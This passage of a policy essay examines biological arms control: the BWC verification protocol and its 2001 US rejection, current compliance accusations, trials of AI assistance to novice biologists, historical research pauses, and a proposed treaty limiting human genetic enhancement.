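The inspectors still took four years to expose Iraq's biological programme. Iraq said it had done only a little defensive research and that its largest plant, Al Hakam, made animal feed. The inspectors found no weapon there, but they learned from foreign suppliers' trade records that Iraq had imported far more nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. The next month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected,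 it also admitted putting them into bombs and missile warheads. The inspectors supervised the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996.

Afterwards the inspectors could not show that no weapons were left, because Iraq claimed to have destroyed them in secret and kept poor records. The American government cited this gap when it invaded Iraq in 2003. Its own investigators later found no biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s. Inspection had worked better than the American government believed. But because a defeated country under sanctions had been able to resist inspectors for four years, a treaty that relied on visits made with the host country's consent looked weak.

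### From an expert study to a draft treaty

The Gulf War and the end of the Cold War created the best chance to add inspectors. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) describes the negotiations, in which Borrie and Lennane took part as diplomats for New Zealand and Australia.

In 1991 the BWC's members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study only the scientific and technical aspects of verification. The experts assessed 21 possible measures, ranging from satellite surveillance and surveys of scientific publications to interviews, audits and sampling at laboratories. In September 1993 they reported that no single measure was enough, but that combinations would strengthen the convention. They also warned that some of the technology was not ready.

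A special conference in 1994 then created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to negotiate a legally binding agreement. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) quote, referred to "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures". Governments remained hesitant about verification, and by 2001, Revill and colleagues write, most Western governments avoided the word and talked about enhancing confidence in compliance.

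The group met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. From 1997 it worked on a "rolling text" in which square brackets marked any wording that a country disputed. Revill and colleagues counted more than 1,200 pairs of brackets in the last version. In spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, replaced it with a 218-page compromise, the "composite text".

This draft, now usually called the BWC protocol, would have required members to declare certain facilities every year, including major biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and some vaccine plants. A new organisation would have sent small teams on "transparency visits" to randomly selected declared sites. If a declaration was unclear, other members could have asked questions and proposed a visit to settle them. A member could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or facility, and the organisation's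 executive council would have decided whether to go ahead. The draft also covered help for poorer countries with peaceful biology.

### What trial inspections found

During the 1990s several governments, including those of Britain, Canada and Australia, tested these ideas by running practice visits to sites that included drug and vaccine plants. The organisers mostly reported that a small team could work out what a site did by touring it, talking to staff and comparing the equipment with the stated purpose. They also found that the hosts could protect commercial secrets through managed access.

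These trials are fair evidence that a visit need not ruin a company, but weaker evidence that it would catch a violator. The hosts were volunteers with nothing illegal to hide, and the governments running the trials generally wanted the protocol to succeed. A real violator would have had months to prepare. The visits in the Soviet Union and Iraq were more realistic tests, and in both countries the visitors already knew from other sources what to investigate.

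### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the composite text, even with changes. Negotiators had expected criticism of the draft, but according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the talks, many were shocked that the United States had also rejected the whole approach of a binding protocol.

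In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, Mahley (2001) began by doubting that inspectors would find anything. The Chemical Weapons Convention works, Mahley argued, because the main ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. If a country leaves such a plant out of its declaration, the omission is suspicious. In biology, almost any facility of reasonable size could do weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. The protocol would have covered an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of that selection.

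Suppose that a country has 5,000 relevant laboratories and plants, and that one of them makes weapons. If inspectors visit ten at random in a year, they have a 0.2% chance of visiting the right one. By comparison, if a country had overloaded one missile in ten, ten random missile inspections would have a 65% chance of finding an overloaded one. Inspectors would need to visit 3,250 laboratories and plants to have the same chance of visiting the one that makes weapons, and they might still not recognise it.

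But supporters of the protocol expected random visits to deter cheating at declared sites, not to find hidden factories. They expected investigations to deal with suspicions about other sites. Mahley replied that the United States had studied the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that even these would not produce "useful, accurate, or complete information".

### Secrets, exports and the Senate

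Mahley also objected that visits might harm the places inspected. In biology, commercial secrets can be hard to recognise and therefore hard to hide. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of a company's market, and the layout of its equipment may be what makes it more efficient than its rivals. A company that concealed such things could look guilty, and a competitor or hostile government might exploit the suspicion. Mahley did not think the draft's protections removed this risk.

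American drug companies agreed. Their lobby group, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, opposed routine visits and would consider only investigations of specific allegations, under strict conditions. Revill and colleagues write that the industry feared the theft of proprietary information. They also quote Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector, who thought that chemical companies had accepted the CWC partly out of "historical guilt" over their role in chemical warfare. Drug companies felt no such guilt, and they had less to gain because the protocol did not threaten them with losing export sales, which had worried American chemical firms.

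The United States was also concerned about biodefence, because it had the largest declared programme and therefore, as Mahley said, the most to lose. An attacker could learn from detailed declarations which diseases American troops had no protection against. Mahley also complained that gaps in the declaration rules would let cheats hide their work. But Washington had itself demanded several of the provisions in the draft's biodefence section so that it could disclose less. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, which were missing from the country's yearly declarations. Some officials had worried that one of the projects came close to breaking the BWC.

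The dispute over exports went back to the treaty's origins. Article X promises members the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and some developing countries saw the Australia Group's export controls as a breach of that promise. One delegation wanted all such arrangements dissolved for countries that joined the protocol. Mahley answered that the BWC was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty" and that the United States had no flexibility on this point.

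Mahley added that parts of the text would make US Senate approval unlikely. He also criticised countries that wanted to define terms in the BWC, which could have narrowed the ban, or to restrict investigations of disease outbreaks.

### How much did commercial secrecy matter?

The industry's worries about commercial secrecy mattered because they added a drawback to a protocol that Washington already expected to achieve little. Mahley's test was whether the protocol's usefulness outweighed its risk. If Washington had expected inspectors to catch violators, it might have asked drug companies to accept them, as it had asked chemical companies. Secrecy alone probably was not enough to defeat the protocol, because the United States could have asked for stronger protections, and Mahley said that no modification would help. Secrecy also cannot explain why the original treaty has no inspectors, since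 that treaty is older than the genetic engineering industry.

Some American experts thought Mahley had the balance wrong. James Leonard, who led the American delegation when the BWC was drafted, told a congressional hearing two weeks earlier that the protocol was imperfect but would make the country safer. The hearing's published record includes Mahley's own testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). An Arms Control Association editorial warned that rejection would be "a stunning mistake" and pointed to the draft's confidentiality provisions.

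It is less clear whether the other countries would have reached agreement without the United States. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002) note in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had backed the composite text as the basis for a decision that July. Yet in May, China, Iran, Pakistan and four others had called for a return to the rolling text, which contained hundreds of disputed points. The Acronym Institute also reports that some diplomats suspected delegations of endorsing the compromise for "cheap points", knowing that Washington was about to block it. Revill and colleagues write that other major powers shared the American concerns to some extent. The American decision ended the talks, but countries still had hard bargaining to do over exports and investigations.

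Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, report that the negotiations broke down that summer. In December the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and a review conference of the BWC's members broke up without a final agreement. The United States rejected only the protocol and remains a member of the convention, though some later accounts wrongly say that it left. Mahley told the group that Washington "fully supports the global ban".

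### Which countries stand accused now?

Because the ban has no inspectors, the most detailed public findings on compliance come from individual governments. The State Department's *2025 arms control treaty compliance report* (2025) accuses two members of running offensive programmes and raises concerns about two more. It also describes their record on confidence-building measures, the yearly declarations that BWC members have exchanged since 1987.

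| Country | American finding | Declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme, in violation of the BWC | Reports "nothing new to declare" on biodefence, and has never listed its military sites |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme, in violation of the BWC | One in 1990, with nothing to report |
| Iran | Has not given up its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes | Two since 2011, both incomplete |
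| China | Toxin research with possible military uses raises concerns, and it is unclear whether China eliminated a past programme | Every year since 1989, without mentioning a past offensive programme |

The State Department says that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and never dismantled it. It cites costly renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, which worked on viruses for the programme, and a Russian law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the programme. The military sites that the Americans and British never managed to visit in the 1990s are still closed to outsiders.

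The State Department is much less certain about Iran. It says it struggles to tell some of Iran's permitted medical and defensive work from work that the treaty would ban, and does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep a weapons option open. It says that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and could probably use publicly available artificial intelligence tools in work relevant to biological weapons.

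All four governments deny having biological weapons programmes. Russia says it complies with the convention, and China says it has never developed such weapons. North Korea responded to an accusation in 2015 by inviting the US Congress to see the institute in question, but no visit took place. Iran says it opposes all weapons of mass destruction, and often recalls that Iraq attacked it with chemical weapons in the 1980s.

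The American findings deserve some weight, especially on Russia, which has admitted to a past programme and has a long record of concealment. But the public version includes very little of the evidence behind them. New laboratories at a military institute could be used for defence as well as attack, and American intelligence was confidently wrong about Iraq's biological weapons in 2003.

Russia also makes accusations. In June 2026 the Russian state outlet Vesti reported that Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, who commands Russia's troops for chemical and biological defence, had said that documents released by Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, proved that Ukraine had violated the BWC. He said Russia would raise the matter internationally. Ukraine and the United States have consistently denied such claims. If Russia takes the charge back to the Security Council, the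 United States can veto an investigation, just as Russia can veto any investigation of Sergiyev Posad.

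## Does a worldwide biotechnology market make restraint unattainable?

Civilian biology, which the BWC leaves free to grow, has expanded enormously since 1972. Each new laboratory or drug plant is another place where a government could hide weapons work, and adds to the number of people who know how to handle microbes. Pessimists conclude that restraint is hopeless. Chyba accepted much of their premise in 2006, writing that biotechnology was so attractive for health, food and business that "its globalization is unstoppable", but he thought a combination of treaties, disease surveillance and oversight by scientists could still reduce the danger.

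### The case for pessimism

Biology has no bottleneck as severe as enrichment or reprocessing, and Chyba expected scientific progress to widen the difference. Between 1990 and 2000 the speed of DNA synthesis rose more than 500-fold. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. Diplomats work much more slowly, and spent most of the 1990s on a BWC protocol that never came into force.

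Many governments also have good reasons to invest. When Chyba wrote, Singapore was making biotechnology the "fourth pillar" of its economy, India claimed 96 biotechnology companies, and Nigeria was considering a $5 billion science endowment focused on farm biotechnology. If one country restricted a line of research, scientists elsewhere could continue it.

The industry has grown much larger since then. Fukuyama reported that American biotechnology companies spent nearly $11 billion on research in 2000 and employed more than 150,000 people. In 2020 the US National Academies estimated that the American "bioeconomy", a broader category that includes some crops, fuels and materials, was worth about $950 billion a year, or 5% of the economy. The data company IQVIA put world spending on medicines at about $1.7 trillion in 2024. These figures measure different things, so we can't calculate a growth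 rate from them, but they show how much money a general limit on biotechnology would threaten.

Companies can also move. According to Fukuyama, Germany's strict rules on genetic research had driven most of its drug and biotechnology companies to put their laboratories in Britain, the United States and other less restrictive countries. But the loss was not permanent. BioNTech, which helped develop one of the first COVID-19 vaccines, started in Mainz, Germany, in 2008.

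Rivalry between governments makes restraint harder. Giordano (2025) argues in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* that as biotechnology becomes more important to national economies, governments have more reason to prefer rules that are "strong on rhetoric but weak on intrusive transparency". A country that builds vaccine plants to prepare for a pandemic also shortens the time it would need to make a weapon, whether or not it intends to make one. Rivals that see the plants still have to guess what the country intends.

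### Competition between the United States and China

In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which the US Congress had set up, reported that China had treated biotechnology as a strategic priority for 20 years and was close to overtaking the United States. The commission thought the United States had about three years to respond. To compete with China, it mainly recommended that the United States develop biotechnology faster, and it asked Congress to spend at least $15 billion over five years.

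China's leaders are also trying to speed up the country's biotechnology industry. In October 2025 the Communist Party listed biomanufacturing among the future industries to develop under the next five-year plan. Chinese companies used to be known mainly for cheap ingredients and copies of Western drugs, but by 2024 they supplied roughly three in ten of the experimental drugs that the largest Western companies licensed from others.

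China has publicly supported biological arms control despite commercial rivalry. It has long called for a legally binding BWC protocol with verification, which the United States rejected in 2001. In 2021 Chinese scientists worked with Johns Hopkins University and an international network of science academies on the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct. China risks little by supporting a protocol while Washington opposes one, so its support is weak evidence of what it would accept in practice.

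The United States has restricted Chinese companies. The House of Representatives passed the first version of the BIOSECURE Act in September 2024, by 306 to 81. That version named five companies, including the gene-sequencing firm BGI and WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for other drug companies. It stalled in the Senate, but Congress added a revised version, without the names, to the annual defence bill that Donald Trump signed in December 2025. The law bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern", and from hiring contractors that would use them for federal work. It gave the White House budget office a year to publish a list of these companies.

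American firms had a lot to lose. When their trade association, BIO, surveyed 124 companies in 2024, 79% had at least one contract or product that involved a Chinese manufacturer, and some said switching manufacturers could take up to eight years. Congress softened the law but still passed it. A government can therefore impose real costs on a commercial biotechnology industry if it sees a security reason.

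The BIOSECURE Act moves work from Chinese suppliers to others without reducing anyone's capabilities. Unlike the United States and the Soviet Union in the SALT talks, neither the United States nor China is offering to limit its own biotechnology, and it is hard to see what either would want in exchange.

### Joy's call to give up research

Joy thought the only realistic answer was "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He argued that building a nuclear bomb requires rare materials, whereas knowledge alone might soon be enough to do harm with genetics, and people can copy knowledge freely. He wanted scientists to take an oath like the one doctors take, and to expose colleagues who broke it. His model was Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons, but that is a poor precedent for giving up knowledge because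 it placed no limits on the drug industry or university biology.

Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, shares Joy's fears but considers relinquishment unworkable. Governments have never managed to prohibit a whole technology that had large benefits. If they stopped research on dangerous microbes, they would have no new vaccines to defend against a country or group that ignored the ban. Natural epidemics would also continue, so Hughes thinks that over several decades renouncing these technologies might be more dangerous than developing them.

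Hughes instead wants international agencies that can inspect public and private laboratories, with penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He cites as one precedent the intellectual property agreements that require governments to act against domestic companies that violate foreign patents and copyrights, or face sanctions. These agreements show that governments sometimes accept strict global rules for private business. However, powerful companies wanted those rules because they profit from patents, whereas drug companies opposed routine inspections under the BWC protocol.

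Hughes concedes that governments and companies don't want to open their laboratories, that violators can deceive inspectors, and that dangerous biological work can be done in buildings far harder to detect than a nuclear plant. The BWC protocol faced much the same problems, and Hughes would take them on for several technologies at once. He replies that the world has "no other choice", but even if he is right about the danger, his agencies might not work.

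### Are imperfect rules worth having?

Fukuyama argues that regulation "does not need to prevent all breaches to be effective". Every country bans murder, and nobody takes the murders that still happen as a reason to repeal the law.

He was writing about human cloning and genetic modification, where a single breach would directly affect only a few people. One successful attack with a contagious disease could affect the whole world, but imperfect controls could still remove most of the risk. As an invented example, suppose that 100 groups try to make a biological weapon over several decades, and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If imperfect controls halve each group's chance, the overall risk falls to 39%. If they cut each group's chance to 0.1%, it falls to about 10%, which might still be far too high.

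Another reason restraint may be attainable is that a ban on weapons doesn't have to restrict the market. A drug company can obey the BWC without giving up any sales, although compliance is still hard to check. Chyba adds that biology does not need an unequal bargain like the NPT's, since every country gains from fighting epidemics. Poorer countries may have the most to lose if an accident or attack led to worldwide restrictions on biology. Even Giordano, who thinks science has outpaced the BWC, says his argument is no reason to restrict beneficial research.

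### Is skill still a barrier?

If biotechnology tools are spreading and are difficult to police, safety may depend on how hard they are to use. Much laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to write down, so someone can follow a written protocol exactly and still fail.

Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security policy, made this case in her 2013 book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* She examined well-known experiments that had alarmed security officials and found that they depended on craft skills particular laboratories had built up over years. Published instructions omitted much of this knowledge, and other scientists sometimes struggled to repeat the work.

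In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extended the argument to whole weapons programmes. She compared state programmes, including the Soviet and Iraqi ones, with Aum Shinrikyo's, and concluded that management mattered as much as individual skill. Scientists learn from each other, but secrecy keeps them apart. Even in the Soviet Union, a new plant that had the documents and some of the experienced staff could need years to reproduce what another plant already did.

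Aum Shinrikyo had money and several scientifically trained members, but its biological attacks failed. Its nerve gas, by contrast, killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Chyba notes that the sect had trouble with steps including turning an organism into a weapon. Its secrecy and preference for loyal members over skilled ones probably made this harder. But Aum is only one group, and it failed more than thirty years ago with the tools available then.

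Chyba expected the barrier to fall because companies and researchers keep packaging difficult procedures so that less skilled people can use them. Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together very different abilities. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. Basic skills are also common, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. Jia and colleagues think the simplest kinds of misuse would require only basic skills.

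They base this mostly on their own laboratory experience. They do not directly answer Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who wrote about whole programmes in which many people had to work together in secret. Their distinction is still useful, because an AI model might supply some kinds of missing knowledge more easily than others.

### What trials with AI models found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that represented the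 main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI users did better on most of the individual tasks. On the easiest core task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

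These results rule out a very large effect more convincingly than a moderate one. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing. The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately.

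The models did well on written biology tests but gave much less help at the laboratory bench, which seems to support Vogel. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* gives another explanation, based on a November 2026 review of the participants' chat records and notebooks by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and other researchers at SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute. They concentrated on one task that began with planning at a computer. The original study had counted 56 AI users as getting an important part of the plan right, but only 12 of them completed the task, which made manual skill look like the main problem.

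The notebooks showed that many of the 56 later followed a plan that could not have worked. Only 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded at the bench, a rate of 41% rather than the 21% for all 56. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% may overstate how well beginners in general would do, because people who chose a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the trial probably understates how much today's models would help.

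AI makes a much bigger difference when the whole task can be done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites trials in which people with modest scientific training produced much stronger plans for obtaining biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. Stronger plans would give an attacker an advantage, but the attacker would still have to carry them out.

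Expert judgement is still difficult even for recent AI models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real research projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. A one-sentence hint helped, so the models often had the necessary knowledge but did not apply it unprompted. Hall similarly reports, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that working scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it at the bench.

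Experts disagree about how dangerous this is. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that models could already guide a motivated person towards a weapon. They relied on examples of what models could explain, which is weaker evidence than a trial of what people can do. In August 2026 a RAND study's lead author said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Skill still seems to be a barrier, especially for a complete project, but AI has already made it easier to learn what to do.

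### Has anyone held back promising biology?

Scientists and governments have paused biological research several times. Chyba contrasts two early attempts by scientists to limit research. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard failed to persuade colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret. In the 1970s biologists restricted their own work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, partly because prestigious scientific academies supported them from the start.

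| Episode | What stopped | Who decided | Duration | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Some gene-splicing experiments | Scientists | About seven months, followed by safety rules | Little at the time, but a large industry later |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Research on how the virus might spread between mammals | 39 flu researchers | About a year | Very little |
| Flu, SARS and MERS, 2014–17 | Federal money for research that might make these viruses more dangerous | US government | Three years | Research grants |
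| Dangerous "gain-of-function" research, from May 2025 | Federal money for a wider range of microbes | US president | Until a new policy takes effect | Research grants |
| Mirror bacteria, from December 2024 | Attempts to create them | Scientists | Indefinite | Little so far |

The recombinant DNA pause began in July 1974, when Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

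People could already see commercial possibilities. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and the patent eventually earned Stanford and the University of California about $255 million. But there were no products yet and no companies with factories to protect. Fukuyama thought scientists had policed themselves admirably in this period, but that by 2002 there were "too many commercial interests chasing too much money" for self-policing to continue.

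The flu pauses affected a small field. In January 2012, 39 researchers stopped work that might show how bird flu could spread between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but waited about a year while governments reviewed safety rules. In October 2014 the US government paused its funding for research expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or deadly. It exempted some projects, and lifted the pause in December 2017 after introducing a review for such work. Companies had little reason to object, since this research produced scientific papers and perhaps early warning of a pandemic, but no products.

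In May 2025 Trump ordered another pause on federally funded research that could make microbes more dangerous in specified ways (often called gain-of-function research), and ended American funding for such work in China and Iran. By summer NIH had suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, and scientists complained that the order's definition was too broad. Officials had 120 days to write a replacement policy, and they missed the deadline. The order could not directly stop research that companies funded themselves, although it asked officials to propose ways to address that research too.

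Mirror bacteria do not exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things can take left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but nature mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism. They asked researchers not to create one and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

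They thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, so nobody had to give up a product. They also allowed research on individual mirror-image molecules, which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Like the BWC, their proposal rules out one dangerous result and lets most of the profitable science continue. It depends on persuasion, and it won't be seriously tested unless someone sees a way to make money from mirror cells.

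These pauses happened mainly where little money was at stake, but their small scale may also help explain them. Each pause affected a narrow set of experiments, and some involved so few laboratories that most of the researchers knew each other. Such work would be easier to stop than a broad technology even if companies had invested in it.

Societies have restrained profitable biotechnology too, though usually by other means. Brown and Duguid (2001) replied to Joy in *Don't Count Society Out* that forecasters often overlook public resistance. In 1974 experts predicted that the United States would have about 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Genetically modified crops also looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until European regulators, Indian protesters and consumers in many countries turned against them. One company earned less than $1 million from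 licensing StarLink, a modified maize, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars after the maize got into other crops.

The resistance proved more limited than Brown and Duguid expected. Farmers planted about 44 million hectares of genetically modified crops worldwide in 2000 and about 190 million in 2019. Opponents had kept the crops out of most European fields but had not stopped them elsewhere. This would be a partial success for people who dislike modified crops, but similar regional restraint would offer little protection against a disease that could cross borders.

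Rules on human experiments have done better. The United States tightened them in 1974, after the public learned that researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had observed 399 Black men with syphilis for 40 years without properly treating them. Fukuyama cites these rules as proof that governments can restrain science effectively. They also bind a very profitable drug industry, which must get consent from patients and approval from ethics committees for its trials. But the rules control how companies test drugs, and still let them sell those that pass. Companies also benefit when patients trust clinical trials.

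### Governments and small groups

No scientific pause on record has stopped a secret government programme. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting in 1975, when their government was already building up Biopreparat. Lack of skill would not stop a large country for long either, because it can hire thousands of specialists and give them years to learn from their mistakes.

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that RAND analysts concluded that cutting off information and materials may stop a person with little training but will not stop a government. They also concluded that threats can deter a government, because it has territory and leaders to lose, but may have no effect on a fanatic.

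For governments, the biotechnology market mainly makes a weapons programme easier to hide and faster to start. Biological weapons are not profitable, so the market gives governments no commercial reason to build them. American and Chinese companies can compete over cancer drugs while both governments keep to the BWC. The danger is that each government will suspect the other, so Chyba still saw value in openness and inspections at large production plants, even though inspectors would probably miss a small laboratory.

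Small groups benefit more directly from the market, where they can buy equipment and might recruit trained people. Yet very few have tried to use biological weapons. Chyba thought analysts paid too much attention to terrorists' capabilities and too little to their motives. A political movement might avoid a contagious disease because it could spread to its own supporters, whereas a sect that hoped for the end of the world might welcome that spread. If most groups hold back for such reasons, wider access to biology need not lead to many more attacks, but it increases the damage that the few groups willing to attack could do.

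Harvard's Belfer Center considers traditional deterrence "increasingly insufficient" as more people gain abilities that only governments used to have. A report published there, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), emphasizes detecting outbreaks, identifying attackers and preparing a response. The RAND study also treats preparation as a deterrent, according to Axios. An attacker who does not fear punishment may still lose interest if doctors can contain the outbreak quickly.

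Commercial demand alone will not pay for that preparation. In 2004 the United States started Project BioShield to encourage companies to develop vaccines and treatments for biological attacks. Hughes writes that large drug companies stayed away because they did not expect enough profit. The government would be the main buyer, as it is for nuclear warheads.

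## Could a treaty limit competition in human genetic enhancement?

Arms controllers worry that a drug factory could hide weapons work. With genetic enhancement, countries would instead be competing over the product itself: a healthier, stronger or cleverer person. The BWC bans weapons and leaves the rest of the industry alone, but a treaty on enhancement could not make that separation.

Jamie Metzl, a former National Security Council official, described the danger of such competition in a 2008 article for Democracy. He imagined troops who needed only an hour of sleep a night or had the eyesight of the best sharpshooter, not soldiers who could leap over buildings. He doubted that rival governments would wait 30 years to see how such people turned out, and pointed out that the nuclear race had led to the "irrational production" of more than 30,000 warheads.

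Metzl's other example was economic. If China had people who were more inventive and could work longer hours, the United States and Europe could accept a relative decline, enhance their own children or try to stop China. He found it easy to believe that some governments would use force. He also expected poorer countries to loosen their rules to avoid falling further behind.

### The Genetic Heritage Safeguard Treaty

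Metzl modelled his proposed treaty on the NPT, under which most members gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Under his treaty, scientifically advanced members would share basic research with the rest, and every member would pass laws to enforce common rules. The two rules he suggested would ban reproductive cloning (the creation of a child who is a genetic copy of someone else) and require that changes to an embryo's genes not pass to later generations.

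Treaty members might give each other's students priority in research programmes and refuse grants to institutions in non-member countries. A country that allowed systematic violations might face stiff economic sanctions. A committee of scientists and ethicists would report on each country every year. Members would regularly renegotiate the rules, including the list of abuses, as the science changed.

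Some people thought countries should settle their own rules before agreeing on a treaty. Fukuyama had argued this in 2002, writing that effective regulation "almost never starts at an international level". Metzl replied that science was moving too quickly to wait. He was roughly right about the timing, since the first gene-edited babies were born in 2018. But many countries had laws by then, and Germany's dated from 1990, so national governments had been able to act in time.

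The other objection was that opponents of genetic research would use the treaty to obstruct legitimate work. Metzl accepted that this was a real danger. He thought the treaty would collapse if enforcement was too aggressive, so the rules would have to be flexible enough to keep the most advanced countries in.

Such a flexible treaty might not stop the race. A ban on inheritable changes would still let a government enhance one generation of soldiers, and Metzl doubted that everyone would regard better memory or strength as an abuse. The reward for joining also looks weaker than the NPT's. Biologists publish much of their work, so a country that leads the field would lose little by staying out.

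Metzl later sounded less hopeful. In *The designer baby debate could start a war*, an excerpt from his 2019 book *Hacking Darwin*, he called an enforceable treaty appealing but difficult. He pointed out that governments had failed to agree on one for climate change, even though most leaders accepted the danger. He still wanted countries to develop common norms.

### How much is an enhanced child like a warhead?

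A warhead adds to a country's strength as soon as the armed forces receive it, whereas an edited embryo would take about 20 years to become a soldier or an engineer. This delay weakens the race, because a government that discounts future benefits by 5% a year would value an advantage 20 years away at about 38% of the same advantage today. Rivals could also watch the children grow up before deciding what to do. Metzl saw the delay as a reason to hurry, because a country that waited for proof would be years behind. Being behind would matter a great deal if enhancement worked very well, but Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that experts doubt gene editing would be effective for traits such as intelligence, which depend on many genes and on upbringing.

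The low use of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) also limits what a government could gain from enhancement. Editing an embryo requires IVF, in which a clinic fertilises eggs in a laboratory. If clinics had enhanced every American child born through IVF in 2023, they would have enhanced about 96,000 children, or 2.6% of that year's births. A government that wanted a cleverer population would have to persuade or force millions of couples to use IVF.

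Parents would be the buyers of genetic enhancement, and most would not have military aims. This makes a race between governments less likely, but parents may compete with each other. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that many parents might use the technology reluctantly because they felt pressure to keep up with others. Parents can also avoid limits by traveling to countries with looser rules, and clinics would have a commercial reason to oppose restrictions. But a government can license and supervise fertility clinics much more easily than it can find a hidden weapons laboratory.

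There is no agreed line between therapy and enhancement, which is a problem mainly for the treaty. Repairing a gene that causes a fatal disease is clearly therapy, but a change that gives a healthy embryo unusual resistance to infection is harder to classify. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises an embryo-editing company, can imagine people arguing that a technique safe enough to prevent disease should also be used for intelligence or athletic ability.

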